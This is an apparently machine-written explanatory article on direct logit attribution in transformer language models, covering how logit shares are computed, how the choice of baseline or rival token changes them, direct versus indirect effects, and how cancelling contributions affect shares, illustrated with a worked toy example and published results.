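# What logit attribution shares reveal about how a language model computes

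## What is a logit share, and how is it computed?

A logit is the score a language model gives one candidate for the next word, and a logit share is the fraction of that score that comes from one part of the network. Models such as GPT-2 turn the logits of all the candidates into probabilities and draw the next word from them. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each logit is a sum with one term for each part of the network. A part's share is its term divided by the total, so a part that contributes 6 to a logit of 10 has a share of 60 percent.

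Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use these shares mostly as a first look, because a single run of the model gives the shares for every part. Switching parts off one by one takes a new run for each part. But it is easy to mistake a part's share for the effect of removing it. If a part supplies 60 percent of the score, removing it can lower the score by much more or much less than 60 percent.

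### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (GPT-2's has 50,257 entries). A lookup table called the embedding turns each token into a vector. This vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, according to Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. Researchers often study this model because of its size. The vector then passes through the layers, and each layer adds to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each token position has its own residual stream, and layers can affect later layers only through these streams.

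GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with an attention part followed by an MLP part. The attention part has 12 heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, uses these weights to average vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Given the unfinished sentence "After Mary and John had walked to the store, John passed a drink to", the model predicts the next token from the stream at the last position, and only attention heads can move information about Mary to that position.

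An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers (3,072 in GPT-2 small), passes each number through a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the width of the residual stream. Each number in the longer list is a neuron. A component is anything that adds a vector to the residual stream, whether a head, a whole MLP layer or a single neuron.

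After the last layer, a final normalization brings the vector to a standard size. RMSNorm, the simpler of the two common versions, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The model then applies the unembedding, a matrix that holds one direction for every token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of the normalized vector with that token's direction.

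Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

### From a sum of vectors to a percentage

Let z be the final residual stream at the position where the model makes its prediction. It is the embedding plus everything the components have added:

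z = c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ

Let u be the unembedding direction of the target token (the token whose logit is under study), with the learned gain already multiplied in, and let σ be the root mean square of z. The target's logit is then

logit = (z · u) / σ

The dot product splits neatly over a sum, but σ does not, because it depends on all the components together. The standard move is to take the value σ had in the actual run and treat it as a constant. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) calls this a fixed-scale approximation, and what it hides is a subject of its own. With σ fixed, each component gets a term:

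contribution of component i = (cᵢ · u) / σ

These terms add up to the logit. LayerNorm, the older kind of normalization, also subtracts the mean and adds a learned offset, so a model that uses it has a small extra term that doesn't come from any component. This procedure is called direct logit attribution. A logit share is one contribution divided by a chosen total, and the simplest choice is the logit itself.

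As a toy example, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the network has two attention heads, A and C, and two MLP layers, B and D, which run in the order A, B, C, D. The target's direction u is (5, 15).

| Component | Vector added | Dot product with u | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 5 | 1 | 10% |
| Head A | (3, 1) | 30 | 6 | 60% |
| MLP B | (4, 0) | 20 | 4 | 40% |
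| Head C | (0, 1) | 15 | 3 | 30% |
| MLP D | (−1, −1) | −20 | −4 | −40% |
| Total | (7, 1) | 50 | 10 | 100% |

The final stream is (7, 1). Its root mean square is the square root of (49 + 1)/2, which is 5, so dividing each dot product by 5 gives a contribution. The positive shares alone add up to 140 percent because MLP D lowers the logit. The calculation uses "added nothing" as its zero point without justification, and a different zero point would give different percentages.

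The same arithmetic can split logits into smaller parts. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and each head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so researchers can compute how much of head A's 6 units came from "Mary" and how much from "store". *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits logits this way, by head and source token. An MLP layer's output is the sum of one term per neuron, plus a constant.

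Published work often reports contributions in logit units without converting them to shares. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of models told not to use a certain word, compares cases where the model obeyed with cases where it used the word anyway. In the late layers, the MLPs contributed +9.7 to the forbidden word's logit in the successes and +12.4 in the failures, while attention contributed −1.2 and −0.8, respectively. Logit units are more informative than percentages here because the comparison is about the size of each contribution, and the totals differ between the two groups.

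When a paper reports logit shares as percentages, their meaning depends on the denominator. *Who is In Charge?* (2025), which studies conflicts between instructions from different roles, adds up what each of two groups of prompt tokens contributed to the target's logit through the attention heads, then divides each sum by the total of the two, so the shares always add up to 100 percent. Suppose that in the toy case head A's 6 units came entirely from the first group and head C's 3 from the second. The formula gives 67 and 33 percent, but the same contributions are 60 and 30 percent of the whole logit, because the formula's denominator leaves out the embedding and the MLPs.

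### Where the method came from

The idea grew out of a cruder method called the "logit lens", which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. The method takes the residual stream partway through the network, skips the remaining layers, and applies the final readout. On the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the results mostly made sense. Very early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, and later ones gradually settled on the final prediction, often well before the last layer. One exception was a passage that used "plasma" twice in the same phrase, where the model's top guess for the second occurrence became "plasma" only in the very last layers.

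The logit lens decodes everything the stream has accumulated so far. In the toy case, with the final scale held fixed, the readings after each component would be 1, 7, 11, 14 and 10. Direct logit attribution reports the steps between those readings. (The lens usually recomputes the normalization at each layer, so in practice the two do not line up this exactly.)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) supplied the algebra that justifies talking about steps. Programmers usually implement an attention layer by joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the outputs, so each head has a well-defined term in the sum. They also expanded the logits of small models into a sum over paths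 from input token to output. A one-layer model without MLPs has one path straight from embedding to unembedding and one through each head. A two-layer model also has paths that run through a head in each layer. If the attention weights are held fixed at their values from a run, the logits of such a model are a linear function of the input tokens. The derivation covered only models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and it set normalization aside.

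In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) then applied this kind of analysis to GPT-2 small, a small but real language model, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. They measured the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time. To find the heads responsible, they replaced each head's direct influence on the output with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names. Three late heads pushed the right name up, and two pushed it down.

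Wang and colleagues then projected the outputs of the three helpful heads onto the names' unembedding directions, which is direct logit attribution except for the scale. The more weight a head put on a name, the more its output pointed toward that name (the correlation was above 0.81). They left out the final normalization, noting that attempts to approximate it were complicated and gave similar plots. This shortcut is reasonable for a correlation, but not for a share of the actual logit, where the units have to match.

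*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) studied how models recall facts. The technique had its present name by then, and the paper describes it simply as an extension of the logit lens. On prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", the study found that some heads promoted facts about the Colosseum, while other heads and MLPs promoted countries in general. The correct answer had the highest total logit because all of these components promoted it, even where no single component ranked it first. Logit shares suit this kind of finding well because it concerns how several terms add up.

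### A share of one logit and a share of variance

Some percentages in current papers are shares of something other than a logit. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained 50 small transformers to predict whether an elliptic curve's rank is 0 or 1 from 128 numbers derived from counting the curve's solutions modulo primes. The rank is a whole number that measures how plentiful the curve's rational solutions are. The models have two layers of four heads each and are right about 99 percent of the time. Because the output is two classes instead of a vocabulary, Konda decomposed the difference between the two classes' logits. The second layer's MLP had the largest mean absolute contribution, 3.2 times that of the first layer's MLP and 7.5 times that of an individual head. All the heads together accounted for less than 15 percent of the logit variance.

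Unlike a share of one logit, a variance share depends on how a component's contribution changes from input to input. Suppose that in the toy case head A contributes 6 on every prompt, MLP B averages 4 but varies between 1 and 7, and all other contributions stay constant. Head A then makes the largest contribution to the typical logit, but MLP B accounts for all of the variance. The logit share describes how the score reaches its usual level, and the variance share describes why it is higher on some prompts than on others.

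Konda's own ratios show how much shares of magnitude and shares of variance can differ. If the factor of 7.5 describes an average head, the eight heads' mean absolute contributions add up to slightly more than the dominant MLP's and make up roughly 45 percent of the summed magnitudes, yet the heads account for "less than 15 percent" of the variance. The variance share is also ambiguous, because variances add up only when the terms vary independently. When two contributions rise and fall together, a rule must assign the overlap, and Konda does not give the rule behind the 15 percent. The decomposition also has no embedding term. This hardly matters for variance, because these models make their prediction from a special token whose starting vector is the same for every curve, but a share of one curve's logit difference would need the term.

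Konda's analysis of single neurons in the dominant MLP shows that the size of a contribution can be misleading. Konda ranked the MLP's 512 neurons by how strongly the output layer weights them, and the summed contributions of the top five separated rank-0 from rank-1 curves no better than chance. Ranking neurons instead by how differently they fire on the two classes picked out 20 that separated the curves almost perfectly when Konda fitted a new classifier to them. Together, those 20 contributed an average of 9.71 toward the rank-0 verdict on rank-0 curves and 1.19 toward it on rank-1 curves. Three of them push toward rank 1 when they fire, but only weakly. The group mainly distinguishes a rank-1 curve by pushing much less toward rank 0, and a list of shares for that one curve would not show the difference.

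### Direct, indirect and total effects

Researchers study what a component does by changing it and watching the model's output. In an ablation, they replace the component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input, and rerun the model. Zero is the simplest choice, but sometimes a poor one. Nanda's *Explainer & Glossary* gives the example of an activation that always lies between 100 and 102. Later layers may depend on that nearly constant value, so setting it to zero could break the model. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. If a researcher copies an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris, the activation carried information about which building the input named.

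McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, sorted the consequences of such changes with terms from the study of causation. The total effect is the change in output when everything downstream recomputes, and it is what an ordinary ablation measures. The direct effect is the change when all other components keep their original outputs, so that the altered vector goes straight to the readout. The indirect effect runs through the other components. With the final scale held fixed, McGrath and colleagues showed, direct logit attribution measures the direct effect. (Usage varies a little: when Wang and colleagues measured "direct" effects, they held the other heads still but let the MLPs respond.)

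If we set head A's output to zero and keep everything else fixed, the logit falls from 10 to 4, so head A's contribution is 6. But suppose MLP D's output was largely a response to head A, and without A, D's contribution changes from −4 to −1, while those of B and C stay the same. The logit is then 1 + 4 + 3 − 1 = 7, so removing head A lowers the logit by 30 percent, even though its share was 60 percent.

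*Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) splits the logits into two parts. If a is a head's output and R(a) is everything the later layers add in response, the logits are the unembedding of a plus the unembedding of R(a). Wendler calls the first part the direct effect and the second the indirect effect. But the later layers would add something even if the head added nothing, so the head's indirect effect is the difference between R(a) and what they would have added otherwise. This difference can't be computed from a single run of the model.

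A component with a logit share of 0 percent can still affect the output indirectly. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, reports late heads in a Gemma model with direct contributions of exactly zero. Ablating them on one class of problems still changed the model's preference for the wrong sign, because they acted through the MLPs after them.

### Additive, but not linear in a useful sense

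Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream "has a deeply linear structure", and people often cite this linearity to explain why tools such as the logit lens should work. John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* examines what the stream is supposed to be linear in. The stream is a sum of the layers' outputs, each with weight one, but the network computes each output from the ones before it. If a researcher adds a vector v to the stream at a middle layer, every later MLP and attention layer receives a different input and responds non-linearly, mostly because of the MLPs' activation functions and the normalization steps. The final state is therefore not the old sum plus v or a simple function of v, and the old list of layer outputs no longer describes the model.

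Hewitt adds that if "linear" means only that a network's output is a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, then every network is linear, with or without residual connections. In a plain network, where each layer replaces the previous layer's output, the last layer has weight one and the others have weight zero.

This second argument seems right about linearity, but it understates how useful addition is. In the plain network, direct logit attribution would give the last layer 100 percent and every other layer nothing, which is correct but uninformative. In a transformer, many layers have a term in the final sum, so the list of contributions carries some information about which of them wrote toward the target token. Hewitt also accepts the one step the method relies on, that the model's predictions are log-linear in its last layer. The objection does show that the contributions aren't guaranteed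 to stay the same when the model is changed. MLP D may no longer contribute −4 once head A is removed, and checking this takes a second run.

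## Share of what? How does the choice of zero change the answer?

In the toy example, head A supplied 60 percent of a logit of 10. That figure takes a logit of 0 as its starting point, and for softmax a logit of 0 is nothing special, because a constant k added to every logit cancels out of the probabilities:

exp(ℓₜ + k) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ + k) = exp(ℓₜ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Here ℓₜ is the target's logit and the sums run over the vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) concludes that logits have no absolute scale, or more exactly no absolute zero.

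Suppose MLP B also raises every token's logit by 10, with the normalization scale held fixed. Its contribution to the target logit goes from 4 to 14, and the total goes from 10 to 20. Every token's probability stays the same, but MLP B's share rises from 40 to 70 percent and head A's falls from 60 to 30 percent.

Every real component adds some uniform shift to the logits, equal to its average contribution over all tokens in the vocabulary. This shift has no effect on the predictions, but a share of the raw logit still includes it.

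Changing a network's weights can change the shares without changing its predictions. Adding the vector (0, −10) to every token's unembedding direction in the toy network changes all logits by the same amount on any given input, so the predictions stay exactly the same. But the target's direction becomes (5, 5), the five contributions become 1, 4, 4, 1 and −2, and head A and MLP B each get a 50 percent share. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) proves the related result that subtracting the average unembedding direction from every token's direction does not change the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of prediction error in training. Some developers add a second penalty, the z-loss, which does change when all logits shift together. It pulls the logits toward a level the developers chose, which makes the level less arbitrary but does not make 0 a neutral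 score.

Models that squash their logits before softmax are an exception. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) discusses the common formula s · tanh(ℓ/s), which keeps every logit between −s and s. With s = 30, logits of 10 and 8 end up 1.83 apart. Adding 10 to both leaves them 1.37 apart, so the odds of the first token over the second fall from about 6.2 to 3.9. An analysis that discards shared shifts therefore leaves out part of how such a model computes its probabilities.

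Keeping the shift can badly distort attributions in ordinary models. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) report in *Every Component Is a Lookup* that GPT-2's raw target logit is around −100, so a component that adds 5 to it has a share of about −5 percent. They tested AttnLRP, a method that passes a score backward through the layers and divides it among the input tokens while preserving the total. To check its ranking of tokens, they zeroed the token embeddings one after another, once starting from the most credited token and once from the least credited, and tracked the target's probability. If the ranking is good, the probability falls faster when the most credited tokens are zeroed first. A random ranking passes this test on about half of the sentences. AttnLRP passed on 99 percent of 300 sentences when it started from a centred logit, but on only 6 percent when it started from the raw one,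 which is so far below chance that the ranking must have been nearly reversed. The test concerns input tokens, not components, but the problem came from the raw logit that AttnLRP divided, and a logit share divides the same number.

### Three ways to set the zero

Centring subtracts the vocabulary's average logit from every logit. If ū is the average of all the unembedding directions, then

centred contribution of component i = cᵢ · (u − ū) / σ

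If a component adds the same amount to every logit, the average changes by that amount too, so subtracting the average removes it. If the toy contributions averaged zero over the vocabulary before MLP B's extra 10, centring brings the shares back to 60 and 40 percent. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, centre their logits for this reason. Another argument for centring is that someone who sees only the probabilities can work out the centred logits, but not the raw ones. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows that centring the logarithms of the probabilities gives the same numbers as centring the logits.

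A centred share measures how much a component contributes to the model scoring the target token above the average token. The average gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, and nearly all of them are implausible. A component that pushes down thousands of implausible tokens therefore gets credit for raising the target, even if it does nothing to separate the target from its serious rivals. A component can also have a positive centred contribution and still lower the target's probability, so Chen and colleagues aren't quite right that centring makes a contribution measure how much a component raises that probability. Suppose the target has a probability of 10 percent and one rival has 90 percent, and a component then adds 3 to the target's logit, 5 to the rival's and nothing to the others. Its centred contribution is almost exactly +3, but the target's probability drops to about 1.5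 percent.

A logit difference replaces the average token with one chosen rival, whose unembedding direction is uᵣ:

contribution to the difference = cᵢ · (u − uᵣ) / σ

Suppose the target in the toy example is "Mary" and the rival is "John", and the five components contribute 1, 2, 4, −1 and 0 to the "John" logit, for a total of 6. Their contributions to the difference between the "Mary" and "John" logits are 0, 4, 0, 4 and −4, which sum to 4, so their shares are 0, 100, 0, 100 and −100 percent. MLP B's share falls from 40 percent of the raw logit to 0 percent of the difference because it adds 4 to both logits. Any constant it adds to all logits also cancels.

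These shares address why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", and replacing "John" with another word changes the question. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a good explanation if the alternative was not drinking, but a poor one if the alternative was tea. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) applied this kind of question to language models to identify which input tokens made a model predict one next word rather than another.

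In the toy case, changing the rival can reverse the answer. Suppose the rival is "store", to which the components contribute 0, 6, 0, 6 and −6. Its logit is also 6, so the model assigns it the same probability as "John". But the contributions to the new difference are 1, 0, 4, −3 and 2, so head A's share falls from 100 percent to zero and MLP B's rises from zero to 100 percent.

Mean subtraction keeps the target and changes the comparison from another token to other prompts. With c̄ᵢ as component i's average output over a dataset,

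contribution to the deviation = (cᵢ − c̄ᵢ) · u / σ

If the toy components contribute 1, 1, 4, 1 and −2 to "Mary" on average, the deviations are 0, 5, 0, 2 and −2, and the shares are 0, 100, 0, 40 and −40 percent. They answer the question of why the score is higher on this prompt than it usually is. (Since σ differs between prompts, averaging the outputs and averaging the finished contributions give slightly different results. Only the second version adds up exactly to the gap between this logit and the average logit.)

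| Component | Share of raw logit | After MLP B adds 10 to all logits | Share of difference from "John" | Share of difference from "store" | Share of deviation from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 10% | 5% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Head A | 60% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| MLP B | 40% | 70% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Head C | 30% | 15% | 100% | −75% | 40% |
| MLP D | −40% | −20% | −100% | 50% | −40% |
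| Total in logits | 10 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Mean subtraction removes a uniform logit shift, which softmax ignores, only if the shift is the same on every prompt. If MLP B adds 10 to all logits on every prompt, its average includes the 10, so subtraction removes it. But if it does so only on this prompt, the deviations become 0, 5, 10, 2 and −2, and MLP B gets a 67 percent share for a shift that changes no probability. It is safer to take a logit difference (or centre the logits) first and then subtract the average.

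The choice of dataset for the average matters as much as the choice of rival. Over ordinary text, a head that copies names will usually contribute little to "Mary", so its contribution stands out on the sentence about Mary and John. Over a dataset of sentences where "Mary" is always the right next word, the same head might contribute 6 every time. Its average would then also be 6, and its share of the deviation would be zero.

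### Why some reference point is unavoidable

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that blaming something for an outcome always involves a comparison with its absence. Their attributions add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for a reference input, which they call the baseline. They recommend a baseline with a score near zero so that readers can mostly ignore it when interpreting the attributions. That advice suits the outputs they had in mind, which lie between 0 and 1, because a score near 0 means the network detects no sign of the label, but a logit near 0 doesn't mean this.

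Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that an attribution method cannot be both sensitive and complete without a reference point. An attribution method takes a function f and an input x and gives each input feature a number. It is sensitive if a feature that never affects f always gets zero, and complete without a reference point if the numbers always add up to f(x). Suppose f returns 5 for every input. No feature affects f, so sensitivity requires every number to be zero, but completeness requires the numbers to add up to 5. With a reference input x′, completeness only requires the sum to be f(x) − f(x′), which is 5 − 5 = 0, so the two properties no longer conflict.

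Logit contributions seem to do the impossible, since they add up to the logit and nobody has named a reference point. To see how, treat the components' outputs as the features and the readout as the function:

f(c₀, …, cₙ) = (c₀ + … + cₙ) · u / σ

With σ fixed and no bias, this function is zero when every output is zero. It therefore can't be a constant 5, and the proof's counterexample doesn't apply. Direct logit attribution is both sensitive and complete here because it has a reference point, the state in which every output is zero. If the readout has a bias b, its value in that state is b, and the contributions sum to the logit minus b.

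The proof applies more directly to claims about the prompt. A network could give "Mary" a logit of 10 on every prompt because one MLP always writes the same vector. Direct logit attribution would give that MLP 100 percent. That correctly identifies the source of the logit, but the prompt had no influence on it, so the share can't explain how the model responded to the prompt. Subtracting the dataset average gives the MLP zero, which is the correct value when the question is how the prompt affected the logit.

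Taimeskhanov and Garreau also show that if a function uses only one feature, a sensitive and complete method must give that feature the function's value minus its value at the chosen reference point. If the attributions for a sum of functions must also equal the sum of each function's attributions, this result extends to the fixed-scale readout, which is a sum of one-component functions. Component i must then get (cᵢ − c′ᵢ) · u / σ, where c′ᵢ is its output in the reference state. So if two people accept these conditions and the fixed scale but report different shares for the same run, they must have chosen different reference states or different target directions.

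### Biases and the embedding

Many models have constants besides the final LayerNorm's offset. The unembedding may have a bias for each token, and attention and MLP layers may have their own biases. If the toy model had an unembedding bias of 5 for "Mary", the logit would be 15. Head A's share would then be 40 percent, or still 60 percent if the analyst left the bias out of the total. Rushing and Nanda keep such a term separate and say only that the logit "can be mostly decomposed" into the components' direct effects. Chen and colleagues drop the attention and MLP biases because these carry no information about the input.

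Whether it is reasonable to drop the bias terms depends on the question. A constant bias can't explain why a score is higher on one prompt than on another, and mean subtraction removes it anyway. But a bias that favours "Mary" over "John" by 5 is part of why the model prefers "Mary", so it belongs in the logit difference, where only the part that both tokens share cancels.

The embedding's own contribution is easy to overlook because no layer computed it. It reaches the logits along what Ferrando and colleagues call the direct path. It comes from the last token, which is "to" in the sentence about Mary and John, so it doesn't depend on who went to the store. Rushing and Nanda count the embedding as a component for simplicity. Leaving it out of the toy total raises head A's share of the raw logit from 60 to 67 percent. If every prompt in the dataset ends in "to", mean subtraction removes almost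 all of the embedding's term, leaving only differences due to σ and to any position information added to the embedding. The term remains if the prompts end in different tokens.

### How much do conclusions change in practice?

The clearest evidence for components comes from the same paper by Chen and colleagues. They traced credit backward in GPT-2 small to see which earlier heads feed the heads that suppress the repeated name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. A first-layer head received the most credit, 13.9 percent, while a fourth-layer head that detects repeated names received 4.4 percent. On matched sentences where no name repeats, the first-layer head still received 14.4 percent, but the fourth-layer head fell to 0.2 percent. The first-layer head therefore ranks highest by raw share, but the fourth-layer head stands out relative to the matched sentences. Earlier patching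 experiments had also found that the fourth-layer head is part of the mechanism. Chen and colleagues compare the first-layer heads to a bias term because they contribute to every prompt, whether or not the task is present.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend this kind of comparison with a small example. A function adds two independent inputs, each either 1 or 2. The first is 2 in 90 percent of cases and the second in half of them. When both are 2, each supplies half of the total of 4. But the first is only 0.1 above its average and the second is 0.5 above, so their shares of the total's deviation from its average are 17 and 83 percent. Earlier authors had seen these unequal shares as a flaw, because the function adds both inputs in the same way. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value far from its mean contributes more to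 an unusual result, which seems right as long as the unusual result is what needs explaining.

Most research on baselines concerns inputs, mainly images. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that a black baseline image can make a pixel seem important just because it isn't black. Raw logit shares have the same weakness, because a large share may only mean that a component's output is always far from zero. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three attribution methods on 500 ImageNet images, scoring each by how the prediction responds as pixels are inserted and deleted. Integrated gradients, the standard method, scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with an average-colour baseline and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. The paper's own method ranked first with the black and blurred baselines, but a rival ranked first with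 the average colour. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the baseline can determine which attribution method scores best even for a linear model.

Not every study finds a large effect of the baseline. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) tried several baselines on text and found that performance depended on them only weakly. But it measured how well the highest-ranked tokens accounted for a prediction, and a ranking can stay the same even when every percentage changes.

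Some of the objections in this literature have less force for logit shares. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) cautions that a model may behave strangely on an average state that never occurs in nature. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about ordinary language models, which never learn to read a zero embedding as missing information. Subtracting an average contribution with σ fixed doesn't require running the network on the average state. (Ablation does run the network on its replacement values, so the objections still apply there.) *FRInGe* (2026) describes a popular remedy for inputs, which is to average the attributions over many baselines. For a linear readout, this gives the same contributions as subtracting the average once, and the analyst still has to decide which prompts to average over.

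### Choosing the rival after seeing the result

Sometimes the task determines the rival, as in the sentences that Wang and colleagues studied, where it is always the other name. In open-ended text, the analyst usually looks at the output first and then picks a competitor, often the runner-up, which makes the logit difference the margin. The runner-up varies from prompt to prompt, so an average of margin shares combines shares from different comparisons. The runner-up also has the smallest gap to the winner, which inflates the percentages and makes them unstable when the gap is close to zero. An analyst who can try several rivals can also keep the one that gives the neatest explanation. The "John" and "store" example showed that even two equally likely rivals can give opposite explanations.

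Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied real mistakes on standard benchmarks in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, so they had to choose a rival for each wrong token. They located the first wrong token in each answer and looked for a better one among the model's ten most likely tokens. If none was suitable, they consulted a stronger model from the same family, and if that failed, they chose a token by hand. They kept a case only if swapping in the rival put the model back on a correct path and the logit difference was greater than 1. This left 17 to 41 percent of the failures, depending on the benchmark. On two of the four benchmarks, they excluded about two-thirds of the failures because they found no suitable rival. The fixed rule makes it harder to pick a convenient rival, but it also restricts the findings to mistakes that changing one token could have repaired.

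To see how much the choice mattered, Tan and colleagues took 12 failures and tried three other plausible rivals for each. On average, 7.51 of the ten most important input tokens were the same as with the original rival. They take this as a sign that their qualitative conclusions are stable, which seems fair for a rough list of important tokens. It is weaker support for percentages, because about a quarter of the list changed on average, and the overlap doesn't show how much the importance of the remaining tokens changed. The sample is also small and covers only input tokens. For components, the easiest check is to compute the shares against several plausible rivals and report all of them, which takes no further runs.

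## What happens when contributions cancel?

In the toy example, MLP D lowers the target's logit by 4, so the other four components add up to 14 even though the logit is only 10. A share of the logit uses the total after this cancellation. An analyst can instead leave negative contributions out of the total, or count them by their size. If κᵢ is component i's contribution, the three possible denominators are:

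net total: N = Σ κᵢ

positive total: P = Σ max(κᵢ, 0)

absolute total: Q = Σ |κᵢ|

| Component | Contribution | Share of net total | Share of positive total | Share of absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 10% | 7% | 6% |
| Head A | 6 | 60% | 43% | 33% |
| MLP B | 4 | 40% | 29% | 22% |
| Head C | 3 | 30% | 21% | 17% |
| MLP D | −4 | −40% | left out | 22% |
| Total in logits | | 10 | 14 | 18 |

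A component's share of the net total is its contribution divided by the final score. Its share of the positive total is the fraction it supplies of all increases to the logit, and its share of the absolute total is its fraction of all increases and decreases, added together by size. Absolute shares need to be reported with the sign of each contribution, because MLP B and MLP D have the same absolute share even though one raises the logit by 4 and the other lowers it by 4.

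The positive and absolute totals also depend on what the analyst counts as one component. Suppose we merge head C and MLP D into a single component that contributes 3 − 4 = −1. Its signed share is −10 percent, the sum of the two old shares, and head A's signed share stays at 60 percent. But the positive total falls from 14 to 11 and the absolute total from 18 to 12, so head A's share rises to 55 percent of the positive total and 50 percent of the absolute total, even though the network has not changed.

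Merging components can lower the absolute total but never raise it, because |a + b| is never larger than |a| + |b|, so splitting them can raise the total but never lower it. There is no natural place to stop splitting. An analyst could divide even a single neuron's output into the 768 entries of its vector and count each entry's contribution separately. An absolute share therefore means little without a list of the components in the total.

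### When the net total is close to zero

Signed shares sum to 100 percent, but they become unstable when the net total is close to zero. If MLP D contributed −13.5, the logit would be 0.5 and head A's share would be 1,200 percent. If D contributed −15, the logit would be −1 and head A's share would be −600 percent, even though head A would still raise the logit by 6.

Logit differences are often this small, since the difference is zero whenever the model rates two tokens equally. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tracked how a 160-million-parameter Pythia model chose between "Mary" and "John" over the course of training. The average logit difference between the right name and the repeated one was −0.753 at an early checkpoint and +3.790 at the end. Near the point where it crossed zero, a head's share could be very large even if its contribution was changing slowly.

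Averaging shares across prompts makes this problem worse. Suppose head A contributes 6 logits on each of three prompts, whose net totals are 10, 1 and −1. Its shares are 60, 600 and −600 percent, which average 20 percent. But its average contribution is 6 and the average net total is 3.33, so its share of the average total is 180 percent. This second figure weights each prompt's share by the prompt's net total, so prompts with totals near zero can't dominate it. The median share, 60 percent, is also stable, but the medians for different components may not add up to 100 percent. Reporting the average contributions in logits, next to the average net total, is usually clearer.

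### Fifty-three components or twenty-four thousand

In real networks the three totals can be much further apart than 10, 14 and 18. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and split it into 46,080 components, made up of 36,864 MLP neurons and 9,216 attention channels. Each attention head computes 64 numbers before its last matrix turns them into a vector, and a channel is one of those numbers times its column of the matrix. The contributions were centred and did not include the embedding.

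Oskin took 115 predictions in which the model gave its top token a probability of at least 0.3. For each one, Oskin ranked the components and counted how many it takes to reach 90 percent of the total. In the toy example, 90 percent of the net total is 9, which head A and MLP B together reach. Reaching 90 percent of the positive total takes three components, and 90 percent of the absolute total takes four, including MLP D.

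In the trained model, the median counts were 53 components for the net total, 11,974 for the positive total and 23,971 for the absolute total. That is 0.1, 26 and 52 percent of the model's components, from the same contributions on the same predictions. Oskin found similar gaps in twelve models that other groups had trained, including these five:

| Model | Components for 90% of net total | Components for 90% of absolute total | Ratio |
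|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 31 | 3,291 | 106 |
| GPT-2 small | 81 | 21,390 | 264 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 162 | 122,212 | 752 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 210,394 | 1,102 |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 590 |

OPT has by far the least cancellation of the twelve models. It is also the only one whose neurons use ReLU, which turns every negative input into exactly zero, so a neuron with a negative input writes nothing.

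The gap depends on how much the contributions cancel. Let M be the opposing mass, which is the total size of the negative contributions. Then the positive total is P = N + M, and the absolute total is Q = N + 2M. Across the eighteen models that Oskin measured, the median ratio of opposing mass to net total was seven. At that ratio, the positive total is 8 times the net total and the absolute total is 15 times the net total, so a component with 60 percent of the net total has 7.5 percent of the positive total and 4 percent of the absolute total. In the model that Oskin studied most closely, the opposing mass was 20 times the net total, so the positive total was 21 times the net total and the absolute total was 41 times the net total.

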